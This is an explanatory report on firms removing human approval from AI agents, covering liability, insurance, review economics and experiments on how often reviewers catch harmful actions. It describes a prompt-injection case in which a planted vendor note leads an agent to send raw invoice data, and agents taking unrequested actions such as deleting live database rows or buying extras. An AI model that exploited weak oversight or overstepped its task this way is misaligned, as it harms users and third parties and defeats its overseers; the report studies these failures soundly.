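# Removing Human Approval from AI Agents: Commercial Pressure, Liability and Insurance

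## AI agents, human approval and the parties to a deployment

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process claims. Many agents stop before certain actions and wait for a person to accept or reject them. This step, called human approval, is a common recommendation for using agents safely, but it takes staff time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls for people to stay accountable for agents but describes continuous human oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale.

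Firms are replacing human approval with technical checks. Sandboxes restrict the files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, and automated reviewers, which are separate AI models, allow or block its actions. Some harmful actions will get past any of these checks, as some get past people. Tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), contracts, payment rules and insurance determine who pays for the harm. A firm that expects somebody else to pay has less reason to require human approval.

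### What an agent does between instruction and result

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, acts, reads the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs human input.

A hypothetical online furniture retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes on a Friday night that a $200 chair arrived with a cracked leg. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and tries to refund $200 to the customer's card, but the card has expired and the payment fails. The agent then sends the customer a web form for bank details, reads the account number from the reply, makes a transfer, confirms that the bank has accepted it and closes the claim, all without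 an employee looking at any of it.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning, and the harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around it. The tools here are the order database and the payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. An approval rule normally belongs to the harness. Anthropic's example is an instruction never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. The retailer could delete such a rule without changing the model, its tools or its tendency to err.

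*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. IMDA likewise separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do. For the retailer, a $500 ceiling on refunds restricts the agent's action-space and limits what one mistake can cost, while having a clerk check refunds restricts its autonomy and changes how many mistakes get through.

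### Where a person can stand in the sequence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" to mean the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Approval is one of these mechanisms. Feng and colleagues classify human involvement by the user's role, which ranges from operator (who plans and calls on the agent for help) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For tracing a loss, a cruder distinction between human review before the money leaves and review afterwards is more useful.

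Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. A clerk at the retailer would see the order, the amount and the account number, and click to accept or reject. Hardly anyone wants this for each database lookup, so firms usually require approval only for selected actions. IMDA recommends it for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and lists payments, permanent deletion of data and sending communications among the irreversible ones. It also suggests that users might set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

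A single approval can cover many later actions, though. IMDA describes the permissions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. The agent can read files without approval. When a user allows it to edit files, that permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) can be permanent for a project or a command, unless the software flags a later command as suspicious. "Requires approval" may therefore mean that a person reviewed the specific action, or only that someone once reviewed a similar one.

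A person can also approve the agent's plan as a whole. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode that lists the intended steps before the agent acts. The user can edit the plan, approve it and still interrupt the agent later. Anthropic added the mode because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts (approval fatigue). The refund agent's plan would be to match each claim to an order, check the policy and pay the customer. A manager would approve that plan, but the approval would not prevent the agent from misreading an account number when it makes the payment.

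Watching an agent and interrupting it works only if the supervisor can act in time. A supervisor with a stop button cannot stop a single transfer that clears in seconds, but could cut short a run of several hundred bad transfers if on duty at the time. Agents can also pause without being prompted. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. This is somewhat reassuring for tasks that are visibly hard, but less so for the refund agent, because a mistaken transfer looks like a success once the bank has accepted it.

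Whether a review after the agent has done its work counts as approval depends on when the action takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person then reviews it as a whole. If the retailer holds Saturday's refunds in a queue until a clerk has read the list, the clerk is still approving them. Once the transfers have gone, the review is an audit, which can at most prevent the next error and begin trying to recover the money. At the loosest of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, the agent completes its task without approval and people may audit its actions later.

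Mitchell and colleagues focus on cases where one person is both user and overseer, as when a programmer supervises a coding agent while trying to finish a job. But in the retailer's case, a clerk would oversee the agent, and the customer who wants the refund never sees the proposed payment. The people a missing check can hurt often had no say in the decision to leave it out.

### The chain of parties

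The refund agent's deployment involves several parties. A model developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. An agent vendor puts that model in a harness, connects it to order and payment systems, and sells the result. (In this report, "developer" covers both where the difference doesn't matter.) An infrastructure provider rents out the computers. The retailer is the deployer, the firm or person that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The remaining parties are the retailer's customers and third parties. Third parties have no contract with the agent's developer or deployer, but the agent can still harm them.

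Other lists divide the parties into more roles. IMDA separates platform providers from the firms that build applications, and adds suppliers of tools. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also counts data providers, according to Burges Salmon's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The taskforce is an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, and the law firm's head of AI advisory sat on the supporting expert group. One company may hold several roles. A retailer that built its own agent would be both vendor and deployer, and would have no outside vendor to blame.

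| Pair | Contract between them? | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer and agent vendor | Normally | Terms of access to the model |
| Infrastructure provider and agent vendor | Normally | Hosting agreement |
| Agent vendor and deployer | Normally | The retailer's subscription |
| Model developer and deployer | Only if the deployer buys model access itself | None |
| Deployer and its customer | Normally | The sale of the chair |
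| Customer and agent vendor or model developer | Rarely | None |
| Third party and developer or deployer | No, by definition | None |

The gaps in this table determine which body of law applies. *AI liability*, a summary by another law firm, A&O Shearman, reports that the Taskforce expects contract to be the main basis for dividing liability within the supply chain and negligence to be the likely framework where no contract governs. Allocations of liability in a contract between vendor and retailer "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

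### One error and three losses

Suppose on Friday evening somebody changes the web form where customers enter their bank details, and the agent begins to read the digits in the wrong order. Most of the transfers bounce because no account has the scrambled number. But 300 of them, averaging $200, reach accounts that belong to other people. The bank accepts each one, the agent closes the claim, and a manager notices the problem on Monday.

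The retailer has sent $60,000 to the wrong people. It recovers $20,000 and writes off $40,000, which is the deployer's own loss. (It must still pay the right customers their $60,000, but it owed them that money anyway.)

The customer with the cracked chair gets the $200 two weeks late and meanwhile pays a $35 overdraft fee. The retailer owes the refund under the contract of sale, whatever went wrong with the software. It is less certain that the retailer must also cover the overdraft fee.

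The stranger is a caterer who has never bought anything from the retailer. A $4,000 refund for somebody else's dining set is paid into the caterer's account. The bank suspects fraud and freezes the account for a week, so the caterer cannot buy ingredients and loses a wedding booking that would have brought in $3,000.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis of tort law, Herbosch (2025) starts from the default that losses stay where they fall. Unless a legal rule shifts them, the retailer loses $40,000, the customer $35 and the caterer $3,000. Herbosch finds this more defensible for a deployer than for an outsider. The retailer chose the agent and could have tested the new form or kept a clerk on duty, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to do so next time. The caterer could not have avoided the harm, so the case for making the deployer or the developer pay for its loss is much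 stronger. For complex agents, whose risks a buyer cannot properly judge, Herbosch argues that the developer should also bear part of the deployer's loss, with a reduction if the deployer was careless.

The customer's position is between the two, with a contract to rely on but probably no idea that an agent handles refunds. The sharpest contrast for the decision about approval is between the retailer's loss and the caterer's. The retailer bears the $40,000 unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it, but it bears the caterer's $3,000 only if the caterer can make it pay. A manager who compares these losses with the wages of a weekend clerk therefore has a reason to count the $40,000 in full and discount the $3,000.

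### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists what a claimant must ordinarily prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the injury. The caterer would have to argue that the retailer owed a duty to people whose accounts it might pay by mistake, that letting an agent send money all weekend with nobody checking fell short of reasonable care, and that a frozen account and a lost booking were foreseeable results.

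The caterer has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The Congressional Research Service notes that US courts have generally been less willing to entertain negligence claims for this kind of loss. If one of the retailer's vans had wrecked the caterer's kitchen, the caterer could claim for the same lost booking far more easily. Agents that move money or edit records will mostly cause pure economic loss.

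Under strict liability, the caterer would need to show only that the misdirected payment caused the loss, not that anyone at the retailer had been careless. The best-known form is product liability, where the claim is against the seller of a defective product, here the agent vendor. In England that route is narrow. According to A&O Shearman's account of the Taskforce statement, it covers only AI inside a physical product that causes death, personal injury or damage to private property, and a refund agent meets neither condition. Herbosch explains how strict liability and negligence give firms different incentives. Under negligence, the victim bears any harm that remains once a firm has met the standard of care. Under strict liability the firm pays regardless, so it has a reason to prevent harm wherever prevention costs less than the harm it expects to pay for.

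Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for the wrongs of someone acting for it. If a clerk at the retailer had approved the scrambled account numbers without reading them, the retailer could be liable for the clerk's negligence even if its managers had done nothing wrong. But Burges Salmon reports the Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for the failures of an AI system itself, because AI is not a legal person. A retailer that removes the clerk therefore removes one person whose mistake the law could attribute to it. A claimant would then look for carelessness elsewhere, for instance in the decision to run the agent without a check.

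The last two terms come from contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses. The vendor might promise to reimburse the retailer for whatever it has to pay outsiders because the agent malfunctioned. That would help with the caterer's claim but not with the retailer's own $40,000 loss. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. If the vendor's cap is a year's fees, say $24,000, the retailer still bears $16,000 of its loss even if it proves the whole $40,000 was the vendor's fault. The cap does not limit what the caterer can claim from the vendor, if it has a claim at all, because the caterer did not sign the contract.

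## Why firms stop asking people to approve agent actions

An approval step takes a reviewer's time and leaves the agent idle until the reviewer answers. It also rules out some jobs, such as tasks that run overnight when nobody is available to approve actions. Firms weigh these drawbacks against the losses that approval might prevent, which are rare, hard to estimate and partly borne by others. Most of the evidence on the drawbacks concerns coding agents, and much of it comes from companies that sell an alternative to human approval.

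### What the prompts cost

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, each of which led to around 10 agent actions, and sometimes more than 100. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file edit and shell command. If half of the roughly 40 actions in a typical session needed approval, and each approval took 30 seconds, the user would spend ten minutes reading and approving requests.

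Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox and needs permission only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions had to run outside the sandbox. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would still take a person six hours. An automated reviewer made the 720 decisions instead and refused seven actions, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

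Waiting for a person to respond can delay an agent more than the review itself. An agent that asks for permission at 11pm and gets an answer at 8am has waited nine hours for a 30-second decision. Trębacz and colleagues write that such stops often make long background sessions impossible and bring "large productivity costs", though they give no figure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10pm. The agent ran until 5am and finished three pieces of work. The same engineer often runs three or four sessions at once.

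Human approval is least workable when many agents run in parallel. A single Claude Code run can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of the agent (Soldani, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). If each copy asked for approval once an hour, the firm would need more than eight people doing nothing but answering requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out more generally that a firm's capacity to review doesn't grow just because its agents can produce more code.

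In most sessions, at least until recently, agents worked only briefly without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The pressure to drop approval therefore came disproportionately from a small group of ambitious users.

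### Users were already skipping approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed usage figures. It reports that 62% of users had bypassed shell approval, either by using bypass mode, in which the agent acts with no approval step, or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands through without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which lets the agent do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff.

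The 62% figure is a loose measure because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" with people who never see a prompt. The 25% figure is more relevant here, but some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, where a mistake may do little damage. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in such environments.

More experienced users use full auto-approval more often. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. The sample included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user, averaging about five a day. Part of the rise may reflect which users stay that long rather than people changing their minds.

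Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems partly right, but some interruptions have little to do with oversight, such as the 17% in which the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In return, the firm gets more output. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode, in which an automated reviewer makes most of the approval decisions, ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). This figure is the vendor's own comparison of adopters, and Anthropic describes no control group. Engineers who switch early may already produce more, or may have work that suits long agent runs. Pull requests also vary in size, and somebody still has to review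 each one. It is easy to believe that auto mode increases output, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

### From option to default

For most of Claude Code's history, users who wanted fewer approval prompts had to look for a way to avoid them, but this changed within a few months in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an opt-in preview on Claude Code's Team plan |
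| April | OpenAI releases Auto-review, a similar option in Codex |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans |

Large companies are the last to get auto mode as the default. In August Anthropic kept it optional for Enterprise customers and for firms that use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, so that administrators had time to review the change. It expected to switch them within about a month, but on 22 October the Enterprise switch was still pending, and Anthropic promised to email administrators before making it. Administrators can also set a different default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

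Changing the default matters even though every setting remains available. Before 14 August, a small company that had never thought about approval had human approval by default, but after that date it got an automated reviewer unless somebody chose otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that the automated reviewer uses, while human approval still takes as much of a person's attention as before.

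Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that users review such changes themselves. The early adopters in Vorwerck's account roughly follow this advice. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action when the agent touches live systems, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, blocks it from sending messages to people without approval. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so they may be more careful than most.

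### Outside software development

Evidence from customer service, claims handling and finance is much thinner, partly because agents do less there. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which fits the idea that approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. However, Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see what happened afterwards in its customers' own systems.

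Many firms outside software have not had to decide whether people should approve agent actions, because their agents cannot take any. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms surveyed limit agents to looking things up. The furniture retailer with the refund agent would be among the other 10% of retailers.

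Among firms whose agents do act, only a minority have removed human approval entirely. In a survey of executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 15% said their AI-powered tasks run with no human approval. Another 30% step in only for high-stakes actions, and 26% approve everything they feasibly can. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, as reported by The Paypers, found that 13% of organisations run agents fully autonomously and 53% let them act alone only on low-risk tasks. Both surveys suggest that firms commonly use risk to decide which actions need approval.

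Some firms seem to be pulling back from removing human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% already let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards that within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The 19-point fall is probably partly due to differences in who answered, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady move away from human review.

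Complaints about delay show the commercial pressure more clearly. IBM surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026, and 75% had seen governance, risk or compliance hold up AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*). Those holdups include much more than approval prompts. Yet *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. So most managers in these surveys want to remove approval but haven't done it yet.

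### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why a sensible manager might remove human approval. Suppose an agent proposes an action that has probability q of being harmful, in which case it would cause a loss L. The firm pays only a fraction s of that loss, the borne share, because law, contracts, insurance and possible insolvency shift the rest to others. A reviewer stops a fraction d of harmful actions, the catch rate, and each review costs c.

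Without a review, the firm expects to pay s × q × L. With one, it expects to pay s × q × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of the review. Approval therefore pays for the firm only if

**s × q × d × L > c**

A 30-second review by someone who costs $90 an hour costs $0.75, which is the value of c. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes a $50,000 loss, the expected loss per action is $5. These figures are illustrative. The catch rate for a habitual reviewer is set at 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command in an Anthropic experiment. The rate for a careful reviewer is assumed to be 60%.

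| Reviewer | Loss prevented per review | Part the firm would have borne at s = 20% | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual (d = 13.6%) | $0.68 | $0.14 | $0.75 |
| Careful (d = 60%) | $3.00 | $0.60 | $0.75 |

The habitual reviewer isn't worth paying even if the firm bears the whole loss. The careful reviewer benefits society overall, preventing $3.00 of expected loss at a cost of $0.75. But a firm that bears 20% of the loss saves only $0.60, so it does better without the review. Careful review covers its cost only if the firm bears at least 25% of the loss.

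These results are sensitive to the inputs. If only one action in 100,000 were harmful, a careful reviewer would prevent just $0.30 of loss per review, which would not justify the cost to the firm or to society. Careful reviews probably also take longer than careless ones, and a two-minute review costs $3.00 and only breaks even for society. But clicking "approve" after five seconds costs about 13 cents, so even a 13.6% catch rate is well worth it for a firm that bears the whole loss. The case against habitual approval therefore depends on the interruption costing more than the click itself, which it probably does.

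The cost of review, c, also includes the agent's idle time. If an approval prompt at 11pm stops an agent whose night's work is worth $200, the review costs $200.75. At the same odds, the prompt is worthwhile only if a careful reviewer is guarding against a loss of at least about $3.3 million. Firms therefore have much more reason to drop approval for long unattended runs than for short sessions.

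The answer changes again if a firm can sort actions by risk. Suppose it can identify a group of actions, such as deletions from a live database, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Careful approval of each action in that group is worth $30 to society and $6 to a firm that bears 20% of the harm, so the firm will pay the $0.75 it costs. By this calculation, firms will drop approval for routine actions and keep it for a few dangerous ones, which is roughly what the Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health employees do.

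The formula treats each action as independent, but real errors often come in runs. In the refund example, careful review costs $0.75, so by the formula, checking a $200 payment saves money only if more than one refund in 160 goes wrong, even if the retailer bears every loss. But the scrambled account numbers affected the whole weekend's payments. A clerk who caught the first one could have stopped the rest and saved most of the $40,000 that the retailer eventually wrote off.

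*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related effect in which errors spread through later unreviewed actions, so the expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. If c is the cost of a review, h is the basic harm per action and β measures how fast errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / 2βh, when that is between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and h at about a third of c, that share is 78%. A firm may therefore do best to keep reviewing about a fifth of its agents' actions even where the average review costs more than the harm from a single action. If errors didn't spread, the best policy would be to review every action or none. The model generously assumes that a review catches every error.

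### Cheap work and scarce checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the same choice across the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The paper ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and gives each task two costs.

The cost to automate a task is its place in the line divided by the available computing power, so it falls for every task as firms add computers. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by the expert's experience. A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment can look fine for years. Firms use an agent wherever it costs less than a worker, and they can afford to check its work wherever checking costs less than a fixed verification budget. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that meet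 both conditions in the Safe Industrial Zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms use agents anyway.

Suppose people can afford to check only half of all tasks, the half that is easiest to automate. If agents are competitive for 40% of tasks, people can check everything the agents do. If doubling the computing power makes agents competitive for 80% of tasks, people can still check only 50%, so agents do 30% of all tasks with no affordable check.

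Several steps in the argument are assumptions, and it helps to separate them from the results.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Computing power lowers the cost of automation; wages, slow feedback and inexperience raise the cost of checking | Assumed |
| The wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power | Taken as given |
| Firms use agents wherever they are cheaper than workers, checked or not | Assumed |
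| As computing power grows, agents become competitive for all tasks, while human experience limits the share that people can check | Derived |
| People do less routine work as agents do more of it | Assumed |
| Experience then declines, and checking becomes more expensive, unless people get extra practice | Derived |
| With no oversight and a lasting gap, agents drift away from what people intended | Derived from an assumed rate of drift |
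| A bigger verification budget never shrinks, and may expand, the share of tasks that people can check | Derived |
| Firms that face little liability choose a small verification budget | Sketched in an extension |

Only the last row bears on approval. The core model takes the verification budget as given, so it cannot explain why a firm would choose a small one. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let each firm choose the budget that minimises the sum of its spending on checks and its expected liability. A firm that faces less liability spends less on checks. At zero liability, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level, and unverified deployment is "privately rational". They also sketch an extension in which one firm's checking helps others through shared tools and knowledge, so every firm checks too little. They leave the full treatment of both extensions to a later version of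 the paper.

The liability term in that extension plays much the same role as the borne share s, and the conclusion holds whatever happens to computing power. The larger model adds a reason to expect the problem to grow, as agents take on work whose mistakes surface slowly and as fewer people are able to spot those mistakes.

The usage figures from coding are weak support for that forecast. Code is relatively quick to test, and many users who have stopped approving individual commands still review the finished pull request, so removing an approval step is a smaller change than removing verification. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI products were concentrated in areas where people could check the output in seconds. Fields with slow feedback would provide a better test, and PYMNTS and others find that firms in those fields are holding back.

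Catalini and colleagues would also object to replacing human approval with AI checks, as firms are doing. In their model, these checks make verification look cheap but speed up the drift, because the checking AI shares the agent's blind spots. They assume that this effect is large but do not estimate it.

### The case for dropping approval

A firm can have good reason to remove approval without shifting costs onto others. In the first worked example, the habitual reviewer costs more than the loss prevented, no matter who bears that loss. If most approval in practice is habitual, most of it is waste. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most proposed actions are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. They seem to evaluate the plan and then approve the individual steps with little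 scrutiny.

Such skimming may be reasonable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes reviewers who skim as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and cites experiments in which people checked AI output more closely when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A firm could make reviews easier and less frequent instead of eliminating them.

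Asking less often can even make approval safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems that watch the same agent. One asks its reviewer about five actions, and the reviewer reads each request properly. The other asks about hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. On this view, the firm should direct reviewers' limited attention to where it does the most good. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer who sees 100 requests a day catches 13.6% of the harmful ones. If the same person saw only the five riskiest requests, which contained half of the harmful actions, and caught 60% of the harmful actions among them, they would catch 30% of all harmful actions with a twentieth of the interruptions.

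Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval prompts drive users to switch off the sandbox or write overly broad rules, which leaves them with less protection than an automated reviewer would give. This is a serious argument, because a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. For those users, the realistic alternative to automated review is no review, and comparing automated review with an attentive human makes human approval look better than it is.

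These arguments are strongest for routine actions inside a firm's own systems, where the firm bears most of any loss and so has reason to get the balance right. They are weaker when the loss falls on outsiders. The firm partly controls the catch rate, because it decides how many prompts a reviewer sees, how clear they are and how much time the reviewer gets. A firm that bears only a small share of the loss has little reason to make reviewers who approve out of habit more careful, and it can then cite the poor catch rate as grounds for removing them.

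The work of checking doesn't disappear either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that it moves to other stages: somebody must set the agent's limits beforehand, keep records while it runs, and check the result and repair any damage afterwards. In the refund example, the caterer had to do part of the repair by getting a bank account unfrozen.

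## How much harm human approvers catch

Whether approval pays for itself depends heavily on the catch rate. The 13.6% used above for a habitual reviewer comes from an experiment that Anthropic published a week before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In smaller academic experiments from the same year, people caught roughly 40% to 76% of the problems shown to them. Differences in test design probably explain much of that gap.

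### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

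The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
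| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so there is little point in paying for both when reviewers are this inattentive.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who met it after 50 or more prompts, the figure was about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the planted prompt. If it appeared after a fixed amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start. That could explain some of the fall, though probably not all of it.

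Anthropic sells auto mode and chose the commands, so it had both a motive and an opportunity to make human approvers look bad. A more serious problem is that the testers faced no consequences for their mistakes. A developer who approves the deletion of a database may spend the next week rebuilding it, while a tester in somebody else's test environment just moves on to the next prompt. Other parts of the design should have helped the testers, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. Developers working on their own code probably do better than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show by how much.

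Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that everybody catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. A firm would want to know which, because in the second case it could find the good reviewers and give them the job. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

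### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

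These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which ended in serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

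Users also chose which mode to work in. If many of them follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause a severe accident. Manual mode also doesn't guarantee that somebody read the command, since many users' own rules let some commands run without a prompt. The comparison involves real users with something at stake, and its result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it is weak evidence about what an attentive person would have caught.

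### Experiments with higher catch rates

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

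That is almost exactly the 60% assumed above for a careful reviewer, but the conditions were favourable. Two in five requests were overreach, and the participants had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. They also spent less than two and a half minutes on the whole set of prompts, so they had little time to get tired. Even so, 88% of them approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

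The harm in Yan's scenarios was visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where it often isn't. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

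Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them about malicious requests, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%. The last screen presented the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With this screen, people approved 24.2%. The benefit of this last change is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, but the benefit of giving people more information is much clearer.

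People also miss a lot when they review finished work instead of answering prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped much.

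| Experiment | Reviewers | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
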